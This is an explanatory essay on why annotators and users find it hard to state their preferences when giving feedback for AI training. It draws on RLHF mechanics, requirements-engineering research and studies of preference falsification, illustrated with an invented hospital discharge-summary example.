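# Why people find it hard to state their preferences when giving feedback to AI

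## How people's preferences are collected to train AI

In AI training, human feedback is what people tell developers about which of a system's outputs are good, or better than others. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first go through pretraining, in which they process trillions of words and learn to predict how a text continues. Predicting text well doesn't make a model a good assistant, because the likely continuation of a question may be another question or a confident mistake. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, which requires, among other things, a record of what people want.

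Some preferences are easy to state. Nearly everyone picks a correct answer over a garbled one. Choosing is harder when both answers are decent, or when the judgement depends on values or on knowledge the person only partly has. People may not know what they could have asked for, and some keep part of what they want to themselves. Two people may mean different things by the same word, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Psychologists, survey researchers and software engineers were studying these difficulties decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

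### The forms that feedback takes

The standard format for collecting preferences is the pairwise comparison. An annotator (a person who labels, compares or rates AI outputs to produce training data) sees a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better answer. In a rating task, the annotator sees one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 7. A score shows how good the answer is, which a choice between two answers does not. But scores from different annotators can only be combined if they use the scale the same way, and some annotators give a 5 to an answer that others would give a 3.

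Developers can also write down principles for how the system ought to behave, sometimes after consulting others, and train the system to follow them. A single sentence can then affect millions of answers that no annotator ever saw. Interviews are slower, because someone has to ask a person about her aims and reasons and then someone has to turn the conversation into principles or examples. But an interviewer can ask why she prefers something, which people comparing answers on a screen are not normally asked. Users also give feedback while they use a product, through a thumbs-up, a typed complaint, or the conversation itself if the developer is allowed to train on it.

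Two documents Anthropic published in 2026 give a partial view of how it collects preferences. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document on training and testing released with the model, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Post-training aims to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's "constitution", the company's written statement of principles for the model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material. The company may also train on the chats and coding sessions of users who press a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise give permission, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

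OpenAI's practice is harder to determine. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, and it worked with experienced professionals to create data that resembles real office work. The summary doesn't mention comparisons or ratings. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the form has fields for the source of the data (public datasets, licences, web crawling, users, other AI models) but none for the format in which people gave their judgements. Neither company's summary gives the share of training data that consists of human judgements.

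### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital is testing an AI system that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient and his family doctor what happened on the ward and what must happen next. The developer asks nurses to compare drafts. One nurse gets two drafts for a 78-year-old man going home after treatment for heart failure. He is on a higher dose of his diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, and is due for a blood test in a week to check that the new dose is not harming his kidneys.

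The nurse picks Summary A, which is half a page long, uses everyday words and opens with the new dose, but leaves out the blood test. Summary B is two pages of results and abbreviations, with the new dose and the blood test both on the second page.

### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train AI on people's choices. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, describes the standard version in three stages: annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer fine-tunes the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

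To collect comparisons in the hospital, the developer assembles prompts, in this case the ward notes of many patients. The AI system writes two summaries for each patient, and nurses choose between them. For our nurse, the dataset records the ward notes, the two summaries and her choice, A, but not her reasons or any hesitation.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score. Nobody ever told the developer what score a summary deserves, since the nurses only made choices. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

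P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator picks A. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, annotators pick it 73% of the time. Training gradually adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Once trained, the reward model can score summaries that no nurse has read.

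In the last stage, the AI system writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This loop can run for a very large number of summaries without human involvement, so a limited number of clicks from the nurses can shape how the system behaves towards patients they never met.

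In the formula, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a choice between two dangerous summaries produces the same kind of record as a choice between two excellent ones. The nurse had no way to indicate that both drafts were bad.

The other property is that the formula gives the same result whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Suppose that 73 nurses in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The formula yields a gap of about 1. It yields the same gap if every nurse is torn and would pick A 73 times out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in three contexts out of four may have a weak preference that is worth training on. They object that models of this family do not distinguish her from a person who has no view, or from one whose choice changes with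 the wording or the order on the screen.

RLHF therefore involves a theory of measurement, though developers seldom state it. In Ghafouri and colleagues' reconstruction, the theory is that each annotator has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and pooling the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They consider this a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. They worry more about value-laden or unfamiliar material, such as political neutrality, harm, and emotional support, on which developers increasingly want judgements. The discharge summaries fall in between. The nurse knows the ward, but deciding which summary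 is better involves several qualities that she may never have had to weigh against each other.

### What lies between a need and a click

Four words need keeping apart, because everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably.

A **preference** is a ranking of one option above another for a given purpose and situation. The nurse ranks A above B as a paper to give this man as he leaves. If she were choosing which one to send to his doctor, she might rank B first.

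A **need** is what would serve a person's purpose, whether or not the person is aware of it. The nurse's purpose is for the patient to stay well at home, and for that he has to learn about the blood test.

A **value** is a standard by which a person judges options across many situations. The nurse believes that nobody should learn more about a patient than their job requires, and she applies this to summaries, phone calls and conversations in the lift.

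A **requirement** is a need written down precisely enough that people can check whether a system meets it. For example, anyone can check whether a draft meets the requirement "Every summary gives the date and the purpose of each test due within 30 days."

The nurse in the example prefers the summary that omits the test, even though the summary needs to include it. A developer who trains on her click, and on many like it, pushes the system towards short, friendly summaries. If short summaries tend to drop follow-up tests, the training pushes the system towards dropping them too. The nurse wasn't careless, since she answered the question on the screen, which was only about A and B.

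For a need to reach the developer intact, a person has to get through five steps, and she can stumble at any of them.

1. *Having a need.* The person must have some purpose that the output could serve. A paid annotator who has never worked in a hospital may have none where discharge summaries are concerned, and she still has to click.
2. *Being aware of it.* If no summary the nurse ever handled listed upcoming tests, she will hardly miss them in A.
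3. *Being willing to say it.* Perhaps she finds the abbreviations in B hard to follow. If she thinks her manager will read the answers, she may prefer not to mention that.
4. *Finding words.* She can tell a good summary at a glance, and when somebody asks her why, she answers that it "reads well". Much of what skilled people know is like this.
5. *Being understood as meant.* She writes that B is "too long". She means that the dose comes too late in the text. The developer takes her to mean the word count.

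Pairwise comparisons are appealing largely because of the fourth step. The nurse can click without finding any words, so the dataset captures knowledge she could never have written down as rules. The drawback comes at the fifth step. Summary A differs from B in length, vocabulary, where the dose appears and the missing test, and a single click gives no indication of which difference was the reason. Thousands of comparisons partly separate these features, since some short summaries will be full of jargon and some long ones will open with the dose, but no number of comparisons will separate features that nearly always occur together.

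The order of the steps is also a simplification, because it puts the need before the question. People often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

### The same difficulties in software engineering

Clients had trouble telling software developers what they wanted long before language models existed. The branch of software engineering that deals with this problem is called requirements elicitation. *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of its methods by Zowghi and Coulin, defines it as seeking, uncovering, acquiring and elaborating requirements for computer-based systems. It explains that engineers speak of eliciting requirements, rather than collecting or capturing them, because clients discover or develop some of them in the course of the work. Annotation projects that speak of "collecting preferences" implicitly assume that people's preferences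 are already fully formed.

*Issues in Requirements Elicitation* (Christel and Kang, 1992) gives an early and clear account of what goes wrong. It was written at the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense. It opens with a remark by the computer scientist Fred Brooks: "The hardest single part of building a software system is deciding what to build." It then groups the problems into those of scope, where the requirements cover too little or too much; those of understanding, within groups and between them, such as between users and developers; and those of volatility, because requirements change. It sorts ten problems from a list McDermid published in 1989 into these groups. The right-hand column below adds a counterpart for each from the invented hospital.

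| Group | Problem | Hospital counterpart (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system has no clear boundary | Does the AI only draft the summary, or does it also book the blood test? |
| Scope | People supply design details that the builders do not need | A nurse asks for bullet points; what she needs is to find the dose quickly |
| Understanding | Users have an incomplete grasp of their own needs | The nurse does not notice that A lacks the test |
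| Understanding | Users know little about what computers can and cannot do | She has no idea that the AI could write one version for the patient and one for the doctor |
| Understanding | Analysts know little about the client's field | The developer does not know who reads a summary after discharge |
| Understanding | User and analyst speak different languages | "Stable" means one thing on a ward and another to a programmer |
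| Understanding | People easily leave out what seems obvious | No nurse thinks of mentioning that the drug names must be right |
| Understanding | Different users hold conflicting views | The nurse wants half a page, the family doctor wants every result |
| Understanding | Requirements are vague and impossible to test, such as "user friendly" or "robust" | "The summary should be clear" |
| Volatility | Requirements evolve over time | Pharmacists take over the follow-up calls and need other details |

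Seven of the ten entries in the list fall under understanding, but this doesn't mean that understanding causes seven tenths of the damage in real projects. Christel and Kang cite a study by the Savant Institute which found that 56% of errors in installed systems came from poor communication between user and analyst about requirements, and that these errors were the most expensive to correct. They don't give the sample or explain how the study assigned errors to causes, so the percentage shows little more than that people in the field saw communication as a leading source of failure.

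Measured against the five steps, the list covers awareness, wording and being understood quite thoroughly, but it has no entry for the user who knows what she wants and chooses not to say it. Christel and Kang come closest in a passage on organisations, where they quote an author who lists mistrust, management politics and staff resistance as sources of false assumptions about a system. Those are reasons to stay silent, but the ten problems cover only users who are ignorant, vague or at odds with their colleagues.

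Christel and Kang's argument about scope applies to AI with little change. Customers, they point out, rarely want a computer system for its own sake. They want it to improve something in their surroundings. The hospital wants fewer patients to come back as emergencies, and a prettier summary is useful only so far as it helps with that. A comparison task shows annotators the summary but not the rest of the hospital. Needs are also hard to separate from designs in practice. Christel and Kang take an example from Colbert in which a client's wish for a "user-friendly interface" becomes a "mouse-driven window environment" in the document, so a particular solution replaces the need. Annotators who write "use bullet points" also give a solution in place of the need behind it.

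They attribute problems of understanding to the structure of software projects. At least five groups take part (sponsors, users, developers, quality testers and requirements analysts), and what one group regards as common knowledge may be completely foreign to another. If an analyst listens to only one group, the result reflects that group's preconceptions and goals. Plain language is the usual remedy for jargon, but it introduces ambiguity. A formal notation removes the ambiguity, but the users who would have to check it can't follow it. Zowghi and Coulin add that such gaps often go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them. This makes sense, because two people who attach different meanings to "complete" will both think they understand it.

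A software client usually has to live with the system, and an analyst can go back to her with a draft. An annotator, by contrast, may be a contract worker who will never use the product, and her task is much closer to a questionnaire, which, as Zowghi and Coulin note, gives people no way to ask for clarification or correct a misunderstanding. Developers can collect more feedback this way, and nobody could interview every future user of a general-purpose assistant. The tradeoff may well be sensible for questions on which almost everyone agrees, but it looks worse for the discharge summary, because the people who know what it is for are few enough and close enough to interview.

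Christel and Kang's main practical conclusion is that elicitation has to be repeated because needs change. Users' needs mature as they learn from the project, organisations change their goals, and groups that went unheard at the start gain a voice later. Christel and Kang cite Rzepka's division of the work into three activities: eliciting requirements from each source, ensuring that the needs of all users are consistent and feasible, and validating that the resulting requirements reflect what users need. Engineers repeat all three many times so that users can see early how developers have interpreted their needs and can object.

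The three-stage form of RLHF includes a way to elicit people's preferences. When annotators disagree, it averages their judgements instead of reconciling them, and it has no stage for validating the results with the people who gave those judgements. Developers do test finished models on people, but these tests measure whether people like the outputs. For example, a nurse who did not notice that the first draft left out a blood test will probably not notice the omission in later drafts either.

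## Not knowing what one could ask for

In the hospital example, the nurse overlooked a missing blood test. There are at least three reasons people fail to ask for things they would want, and a developer who hopes to hear about those things has to address each one differently.

The nurse may not know that an option exists. The AI system could write one summary for the patient and another for his family doctor, but she has only ever seen one summary per patient, so she judges every draft as a compromise between two readers. If asked what she wants, she won't mention separate versions, so somebody has to show her an example of both.

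The nurse is busy comparing two drafts and may not have thought of one of her own objectives. She would like the man's daughter, who fills his pill box every Sunday, to be able to follow the summary too. Nobody mentions the daughter, but if somebody did, the nurse would agree at once.

Or she may leave something out because it seems too obvious to say. On her ward, every nurse tells heart failure patients to weigh themselves each morning and to phone if their weight jumps, because a sudden gain can mean that the body is holding on to water. She wouldn't think to mention this to a developer, just as she wouldn't think to mention that the summary needs the patient's name on it. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but does not, or cannot readily, put into words. It is usually convenient. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements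 engineering* that it spares people from spelling everything out, provided they share an understanding of whatever goes unsaid. A nurse shares that understanding with the other nurses on her ward but not with a programmer.

### The known/unknown grid

Requirements researchers sort such situations into categories that go back to Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Unknown knowns*, written for a panel discussion on requirements engineering, adds a fourth category, the one in its title, for knowledge that a client has but the analyst never gets. Gervasi and colleagues built a framework around the four categories, and Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) used it to review the field in *Requirements elicitation: towards the unknown unknowns*. The definitions below follow *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation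 Interviews* by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), who tried the framework in 34 simulated client-analyst interviews.

| Cell | Definition | The nurse (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The client has successfully passed the information to the analyst | She has told the developer that the new dose must come first |
| Known unknown | The client has not said it, but the analyst knows or suspects that she has the information | The developer knows that she has a routine for explaining medicines and has yet to ask about it |
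| Unknown known | The client could say it but doesn't, and the analyst is unaware that there is anything to ask about | Patients must weigh themselves every morning |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them has the information | A new regulation on discharge summaries, which neither has heard of |

One of Ferrari and colleagues' clients, an art historian, wanted software to help match paintings to painters. He knew that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, in specialised archives, but he didn't think this mattered for the system. This unknown known came out only because the analyst, wrongly assuming the archives were digital, happened to ask which image format they used.

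Another client, a doctor, asked for a system that would cut unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. The cases he described didn't fit that goal, and the analyst said so. After hesitating for about ten seconds, the doctor decided the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a skin condition might be severe. Ferrari and colleagues count this second goal as an unknown unknown. The nurse's wish to include the daughter is closer to an unknown known, since the nurse would agree to it without working anything out. So an objective a person hasn't thought of can fall into either category, depending on how much thinking it takes to reach it.

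The unknown known also covers different kinds of problem. *Unknown knowns* lists four ways a client can end up withholding knowledge: on purpose, for some advantage; by accident, because she doesn't see its worth; because she tries to explain it and fails; or because she doesn't realise she has it. A client who withholds something on purpose knows she has it, so her problem is different from the nurse's.

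The definitions in the table don't cover an option that the developer knows about and the nurse doesn't, such as the separate summary for the family doctor. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use "known unknown" for this case, where the engineer is aware of something and the client is not. The developer has to ask the nurse about a known unknown in Ferrari and colleagues' sense, but tell her about one in Ahmad and colleagues' sense. Ahmad and colleagues add that AI projects have many unknown unknowns early on, because some outcomes become known only after the developers have trained the model on data. Until then, the developer may have nothing reliable to tell her.

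Analysts can also be wrong about which cell they are in. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to detect early signs of dementia from the way people use their computers. At first the analysts thought they had a known unknown, because they knew which experts to ask and what to ask about, and only the detail seemed to be missing. They then had to adapt their method because of problems with terminology and limited agreement among the experts, and they ended up with a partial model of how dementia shows up in computer use. Some of the knowledge they had set out to collect didn't yet exist in an agreed form.

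### How many of their own objectives people miss

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) provide the clearest measurements of forgotten objectives in *Generating Objectives*. They asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and matched their own entries to the items they had ticked. Any ticked item without a match was an objective that the student considered relevant but had not thought of.

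In the first two studies, the decision was which business school to attend, a choice the participants had already made in real life. In the third, students looking for a summer internship listed their objectives for choosing one. They had a week to think about it and got a reminder halfway through.

| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executives | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
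| Usable sample | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the prepared list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, missed at first (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

In all three studies, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The missed objectives were often important. The executives ranked their top ten a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which entries were their own. Of these executives, 35% had failed to list the objective they now put first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship seekers rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had thought of themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

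Laziness doesn't seem to explain why participants left items off their own lists. If it did, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items afterwards, and Bond and colleagues found no such pattern in their first study. A more serious worry is that ticking a box takes no effort, and a sensible-sounding item may look relevant merely because it is on the page. In the internship study, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and its average rating was only 2.9. That suggests people weren't rating everything highly. But the added objective appeared only at the rating stage, so it is unclear how many people would have ticked it. Participants also introduced a bias in the other direction by generously matching their own entries to the list. One matched a "multicultural" group of colleagues to the chance to meet senior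 managers.

Experienced people with more at stake did no better in a business case that Bond and colleagues describe. Keeney interviewed 12 Seagate Software executives for about an hour each about the new company's objectives, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%. This measure is looser than those in the experiments, since an executive may have left out a colleague's objective because he cared less about it. But the group agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve.

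The studies show that a blank text box is a poor way to find out what someone cares about. For AI developers, this applies most directly to written feedback and to principles that people draft from scratch. The studies don't show that people who miss objectives go on to make worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the loss seems easy to prevent. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) identifies two causes. People consider too narrow a range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough to name each one within that range. In three further experiments, Bond and colleagues tested several kinds of help, two of which led people to list more objectives without a drop in quality. One was giving them the names of categories, and the other was warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better.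 An annotation form for discharge summaries could easily supply category names by printing "medicines", "follow-up" and "people at home" above the text box.

### What a menu of two leaves out

Pairwise comparisons spare people from having to describe what they want from scratch, but limit them to choosing between the drafts they are shown. Suppose the nurse gets a second pair of drafts for the same man. Both give the new dose and the date of the blood test, Draft P in everyday words and Draft Q in abbreviations. Neither includes an instruction to weigh himself each morning and phone the ward if his weight jumps. The nurse needs that instruction most, because the phone call could save him an emergency admission. A third draft, R, would have included it, but the AI system never wrote that draft.

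She picks P over Q. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to rank three drafts, and her choice rules out the three in which Q beats P. That leaves P-Q-R, P-R-Q and R-P-Q, so R could still come last, second or first.

The same gap appears in the arithmetic of the reward model. Take a very simple one that scores drafts on two features:

r = a × (plain language) + b × (weighing instruction)

Each feature counts as 1 if the draft has it and 0 if it doesn't, and training has to find the weights a and b. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two scores, which for this pair is

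rP - rQ = a × (1 - 0) + b × (0 - 0) = a

and b has dropped out. A thousand more nurses comparing P with Q would pin down a more precisely and leave b exactly as uncertain as before. The same would happen if both drafts contained the instruction.

To learn b, the developer needs pairs in which one draft has the instruction and the other lacks it. If the AI system includes the instruction in 1 draft out of 100, about 2 random pairs in 100 will differ in this way (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). A project with 10,000 comparisons would have about 200 useful pairs, which may be enough. If the instruction appears in only 1 draft out of 10,000, the same project would have about two.

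Real reward models have far more than two features, and developers usually build them from a pretrained language model, so R would still get some score. That score would come from patterns in other text and other comparisons. It might be right, but it wouldn't be based on what the nurses know about weighing. A "neither is good enough" button would help a nurse who sees that something is missing, and a text box would let her name it, but these additions wouldn't help a nurse who hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

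### How varied the answers on offer are

The less varied a set of answers is, the more often it leaves out the one a person would have chosen. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* for ordinary chatbot requests, such as help with writing or travel tips. They prepared three answers to each of 60 prompts, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one in between, and added a language model's default answer as a fourth. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each person picked a favourite answer for each of 20 prompts.

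The main analysis uses two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other goes from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression, which puts individual autonomy first. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used an automated judge built on GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. The judge was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers whose position the researchers already knew.

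In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle but spread into all four corners. The models' English answers were almost all in one corner, secular and self-expressive, and covered a region containing only 41% of the human scores. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the traditional side. Some of the spread among people must be noise, since each person's score is based on about seven choices per scale, but that noise can't explain why 21 models from different developers were in the same corner.

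For annotation, the range within a single set of answers matters most, and a set usually holds at most four. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values. They describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and hopes for a reply that affirms her faith. If all the replies on the screen are secular, her choice shows only which secular reply she minds least.

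The researchers also tested how this affects training, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset whose answers came from 21 models. The automated judge replaced the annotators and chose whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition. They then trained models on its choices using four methods. Training barely moved the models towards the chosen value, and the fine-tuned versions beat the originals at rates close to chance. The judge applied one value throughout, so the limit was the set of answers it could choose from, not forgetfulness or vagueness. The experiment doesn't show that real people would prefer the retrained models, since the same judge also did the final scoring.

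Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to generate the candidates together, so that including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling, and they produced it by simply asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. Fine-tuned models now beat the originals in around 70 to 90% of comparisons. The team used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators.

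Even so, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer. The technique also varies the answers only in ways that somebody thought to request. A request for diverse values would probably not have produced the weighing instruction, which has nothing to do with tradition or self-expression. To get it, somebody would have had to ask for drafts that differ in what they tell the patient to do.

### Criteria that change along the way

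Showing people a wider range of answers has a side effect, because they learn from the answers they see. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the term "criteria drift" for a pattern they noticed while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and the user edits them. While a model writes several candidate tests for each criterion, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

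This design assumes that users have criteria and apply them. Shankar and colleagues had nine professionals who work with language models try it on a task adapted from a real product. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Letting them grade first didn't solve the problem, because they kept refining their criteria as they graded more and sometimes went back to change earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged outputs. Nine people and one task are weak evidence for such a general claim, though the claim fits what requirements engineers have long reported about clients and early versions of software.

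In the hospital, the nurse might approve nine short, plain drafts and then see a tenth that includes the weighing instruction. From then on she wants it in every summary. Her first nine answers no longer reflect her view, but they stay in the dataset unless somebody lets her revise them. A colleague who saw the tenth draft first would have judged all the others differently.

The later criteria may partly be a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants wrote criteria before they saw any outputs and revised them afterwards. They too refined and added criteria, and the additions leaned towards formatting and readability. The study therefore raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine. One way to find out would be to give two groups of nurses different batches of drafts. If both groups arrive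 at similar criteria, they have probably discovered something about their needs. If each group's criteria reflect the quirks of its own batch, a developer who trains a model on them will be fitting it to those quirks.

The focus on formatting also makes sense given the missing draft R. Readers tend to notice what is on the page, such as bullet points and long sentences. A nurse can grade a hundred drafts and develop firm views on headings without ever thinking of the instruction they all omit.

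### Whether recognising is enough

Defenders of pairwise comparisons can reply that the method is meant to work without people listing their objectives or knowing what is possible. People only have to recognise the better answer when they see it, and most are good at that.

The experiments on objectives partly support them. Unaided, the full-time students came up with 6.0 of their relevant objectives, and the total rose to 13.6 once they could read a list. Recognition is far easier than recall. It is also enough for comparing a garbled answer with a clear one, or a rude reply with a polite one, because anyone can see the relevant difference on the screen.

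But those students read a list of 28 items that the researchers had drawn up, with help from earlier students, to cover what people care about. An annotator sees two or four model answers that nobody designed for that purpose. The students also only had to recognise items printed in front of them. The experiments did not test whether people can notice that something is missing, which is a different task.

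Menus of suggestions may also discourage people from saying what is missing. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) describes a preliminary study of eight people in four pairs. One member of each pair worked on a task, such as choosing a gift, once with GPT-4 and once with the other member acting as a human assistant. With the human assistant, users said what was wrong with a suggestion and explained their circumstances, often because the assistant had asked. GPT-4 gave them long lists of suggestions, and they tended to pick out the parts they liked and say nothing about the rest. The users could speak to the human but had to type to the model, which may explain some of the difference, and four users are too few to establish a general habit. Current assistants may also ask more questions than GPT-4 did.

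People can fail to recognize the right option even when it is on the screen, as the nurse did when she passed over Summary B, which included the blood test. If a colleague, an AI interviewer or a question on a form had first prompted her to consider what the patient must do in the coming week, she would probably have thought of the test and looked for it in both drafts.

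## Knowing what one wants but not saying it

Prompts and checklists help a nurse who hasn't thought of something, but not one who has thought of it, could put it into words, and still keeps it to herself or tells the developer something else. This reluctance occurs at the third of the five steps between a need and a click. It differs from having no opinion, which Ghafouri and colleagues suspect lies behind many annotations. Reluctance is hard to spot because the record looks the same whether a nurse hides an objection or has none.

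People hold back for several reasons, often more than one at a time. The nurse finds the abbreviations in Summary B hard to follow, but she writes on the form that A is "kinder to the patient" because she doesn't want to look ignorant. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. She may also think the hospital shouldn't let an AI system write summaries at all, but fear saying so because her manager bought the system and her contract comes up for renewal in March. She may have private reasons for her choices, such as what went wrong when her father came home from hospital, that she doesn't want to share with a software company. She may be polite because the developer has clearly worked hard on the drafts and is standing next to her. Sometimes she is trying to help. The developer has mentioned length three times, so she concludes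 that he wants short summaries and picks the short ones.

An anonymous form removes most of people's fear of stating their preferences, provided they believe that nobody can trace it. People also become less polite once the developer leaves the room. Neither anonymity nor the developer's absence makes any difference when people are guessing what the developer wants, because then they don't think they are hiding anything.

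### Public and private preferences

The economist Timur Kuran named the general pattern preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a person's public preference as the one he conveys to others, and his private preference as "what he would express in the absence of social pressures". He falsifies his preference when the public preference he chooses differs from his private one. The definition fits the nurse who praises the AI system to her manager, but not the nurse who overlooked the missing blood test, because she would have made the same choice without social pressure.

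doc.surf's *Preference falsification*, an encyclopedia article, traces the term to a 1987 paper in which Kuran showed that widely disliked policies may appear popular. The same can happen to a style of summary. Suppose that 60 nurses in 100 privately prefer a longer draft and 40 a shorter one. The ward manager has praised the short format, and 20 of the 60 go along with her, so the developer counts 60 clicks for the short draft. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, honest choices would have put the short draft about 0.4 points below the long one. The recorded choices put it about 0.4 points above. Recruiting another thousand nurses from wards like this one would only make the developer more confident of the wrong answer.

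Some people say what they want even when others hide their preferences. *Can "Preference Falsification" Be Defeated?* reproduces a passage in which Kuran argues that people also get satisfaction from expressing what they believe, and lose it when they conceal their beliefs. If so, a nurse who feels strongly about discharge summaries is more likely to speak up than a colleague with a mild preference, and a developer who listens to those who speak up may badly misjudge what everyone else wants.

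### Who speaks for the users

An organisation can also keep people from saying what they want by leaving them out of meetings. Al-Rawas and Easterbrook (1996), in *Communication Problems in Requirements Engineering*, studied how this happens in software projects. They interviewed six developers and five clients informally, and taped most of the conversations. Then they sent one questionnaire to developers and another to users, at more than 50 companies in the UK and Oman. They got answers from 37 developers and 32 users. Of the users, 18 had helped specify their new system and 14 had not.

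Developers relied heavily on the client's managers to pick the users' representatives. According to the interviews, the managers tried to let developers talk to the right people without disrupting the rest of the business. Of the users who took part, 56% said the project interfered little or not at all with their other duties. That was less interference than Al-Rawas and Easterbrook had expected, and they suspect that managers chose people with this in mind. Committee members often had authority but little contact with the low-level tasks, which were often the ones that needed computerising. In the hospital, the head of nursing would attend, but the night nurse who takes calls from confused families would not.

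The study is limited as evidence of reluctance because Al-Rawas and Easterbrook found respondents partly through personal contacts and didn't compare what users said in meetings with what they privately thought. But their account of how managers choose representatives suggests that a user who attends these meetings may have been chosen by the manager she would have to contradict.

Al-Rawas and Easterbrook also found that only 15% of developers linked each requirement to a named person, while 70% linked it to a user group or department. They regard this as a weakness, because a developer who finds two requirements in conflict needs to know whom to ask. But a group label protects users who are reluctant to say what they want. As a compromise, someone outside the hospital's management could keep the list of names.

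The Software Engineering Institute's *Requirements Engineering and Analysis Workshop Proceedings* (1991) record similar complaints from a meeting of 38 people, mainly military and government staff. The group on elicitation wanted to educate managers and remove contractual, legal and financial barriers between people who needed to talk. Another group said that after an expensive misunderstanding, those who wrote the requirements and those who built the system blame each other, and nobody corrects the problem for the next project. The organisers had largely kept industry and vendors away, which they report allowed freer discussion of policy and funding.

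### Paid for the expected answer

Paid annotators usually have less protection than a hospital nurse. AFP (2025) reports that most data labellers are freelancers or on short contracts, without any of the protections employees have. Anthropic told the agency that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said that it has strict rules for subcontractors on fair pay and workplace safety. Neither assurance covers whether a labeller can safely disagree. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports that non-compete clauses and a lack of recognised experience keep many people in Kenya in data work, including an accounting graduate who had spent eight years in it. People who can't easily leave have good reason to keep the requester happy.

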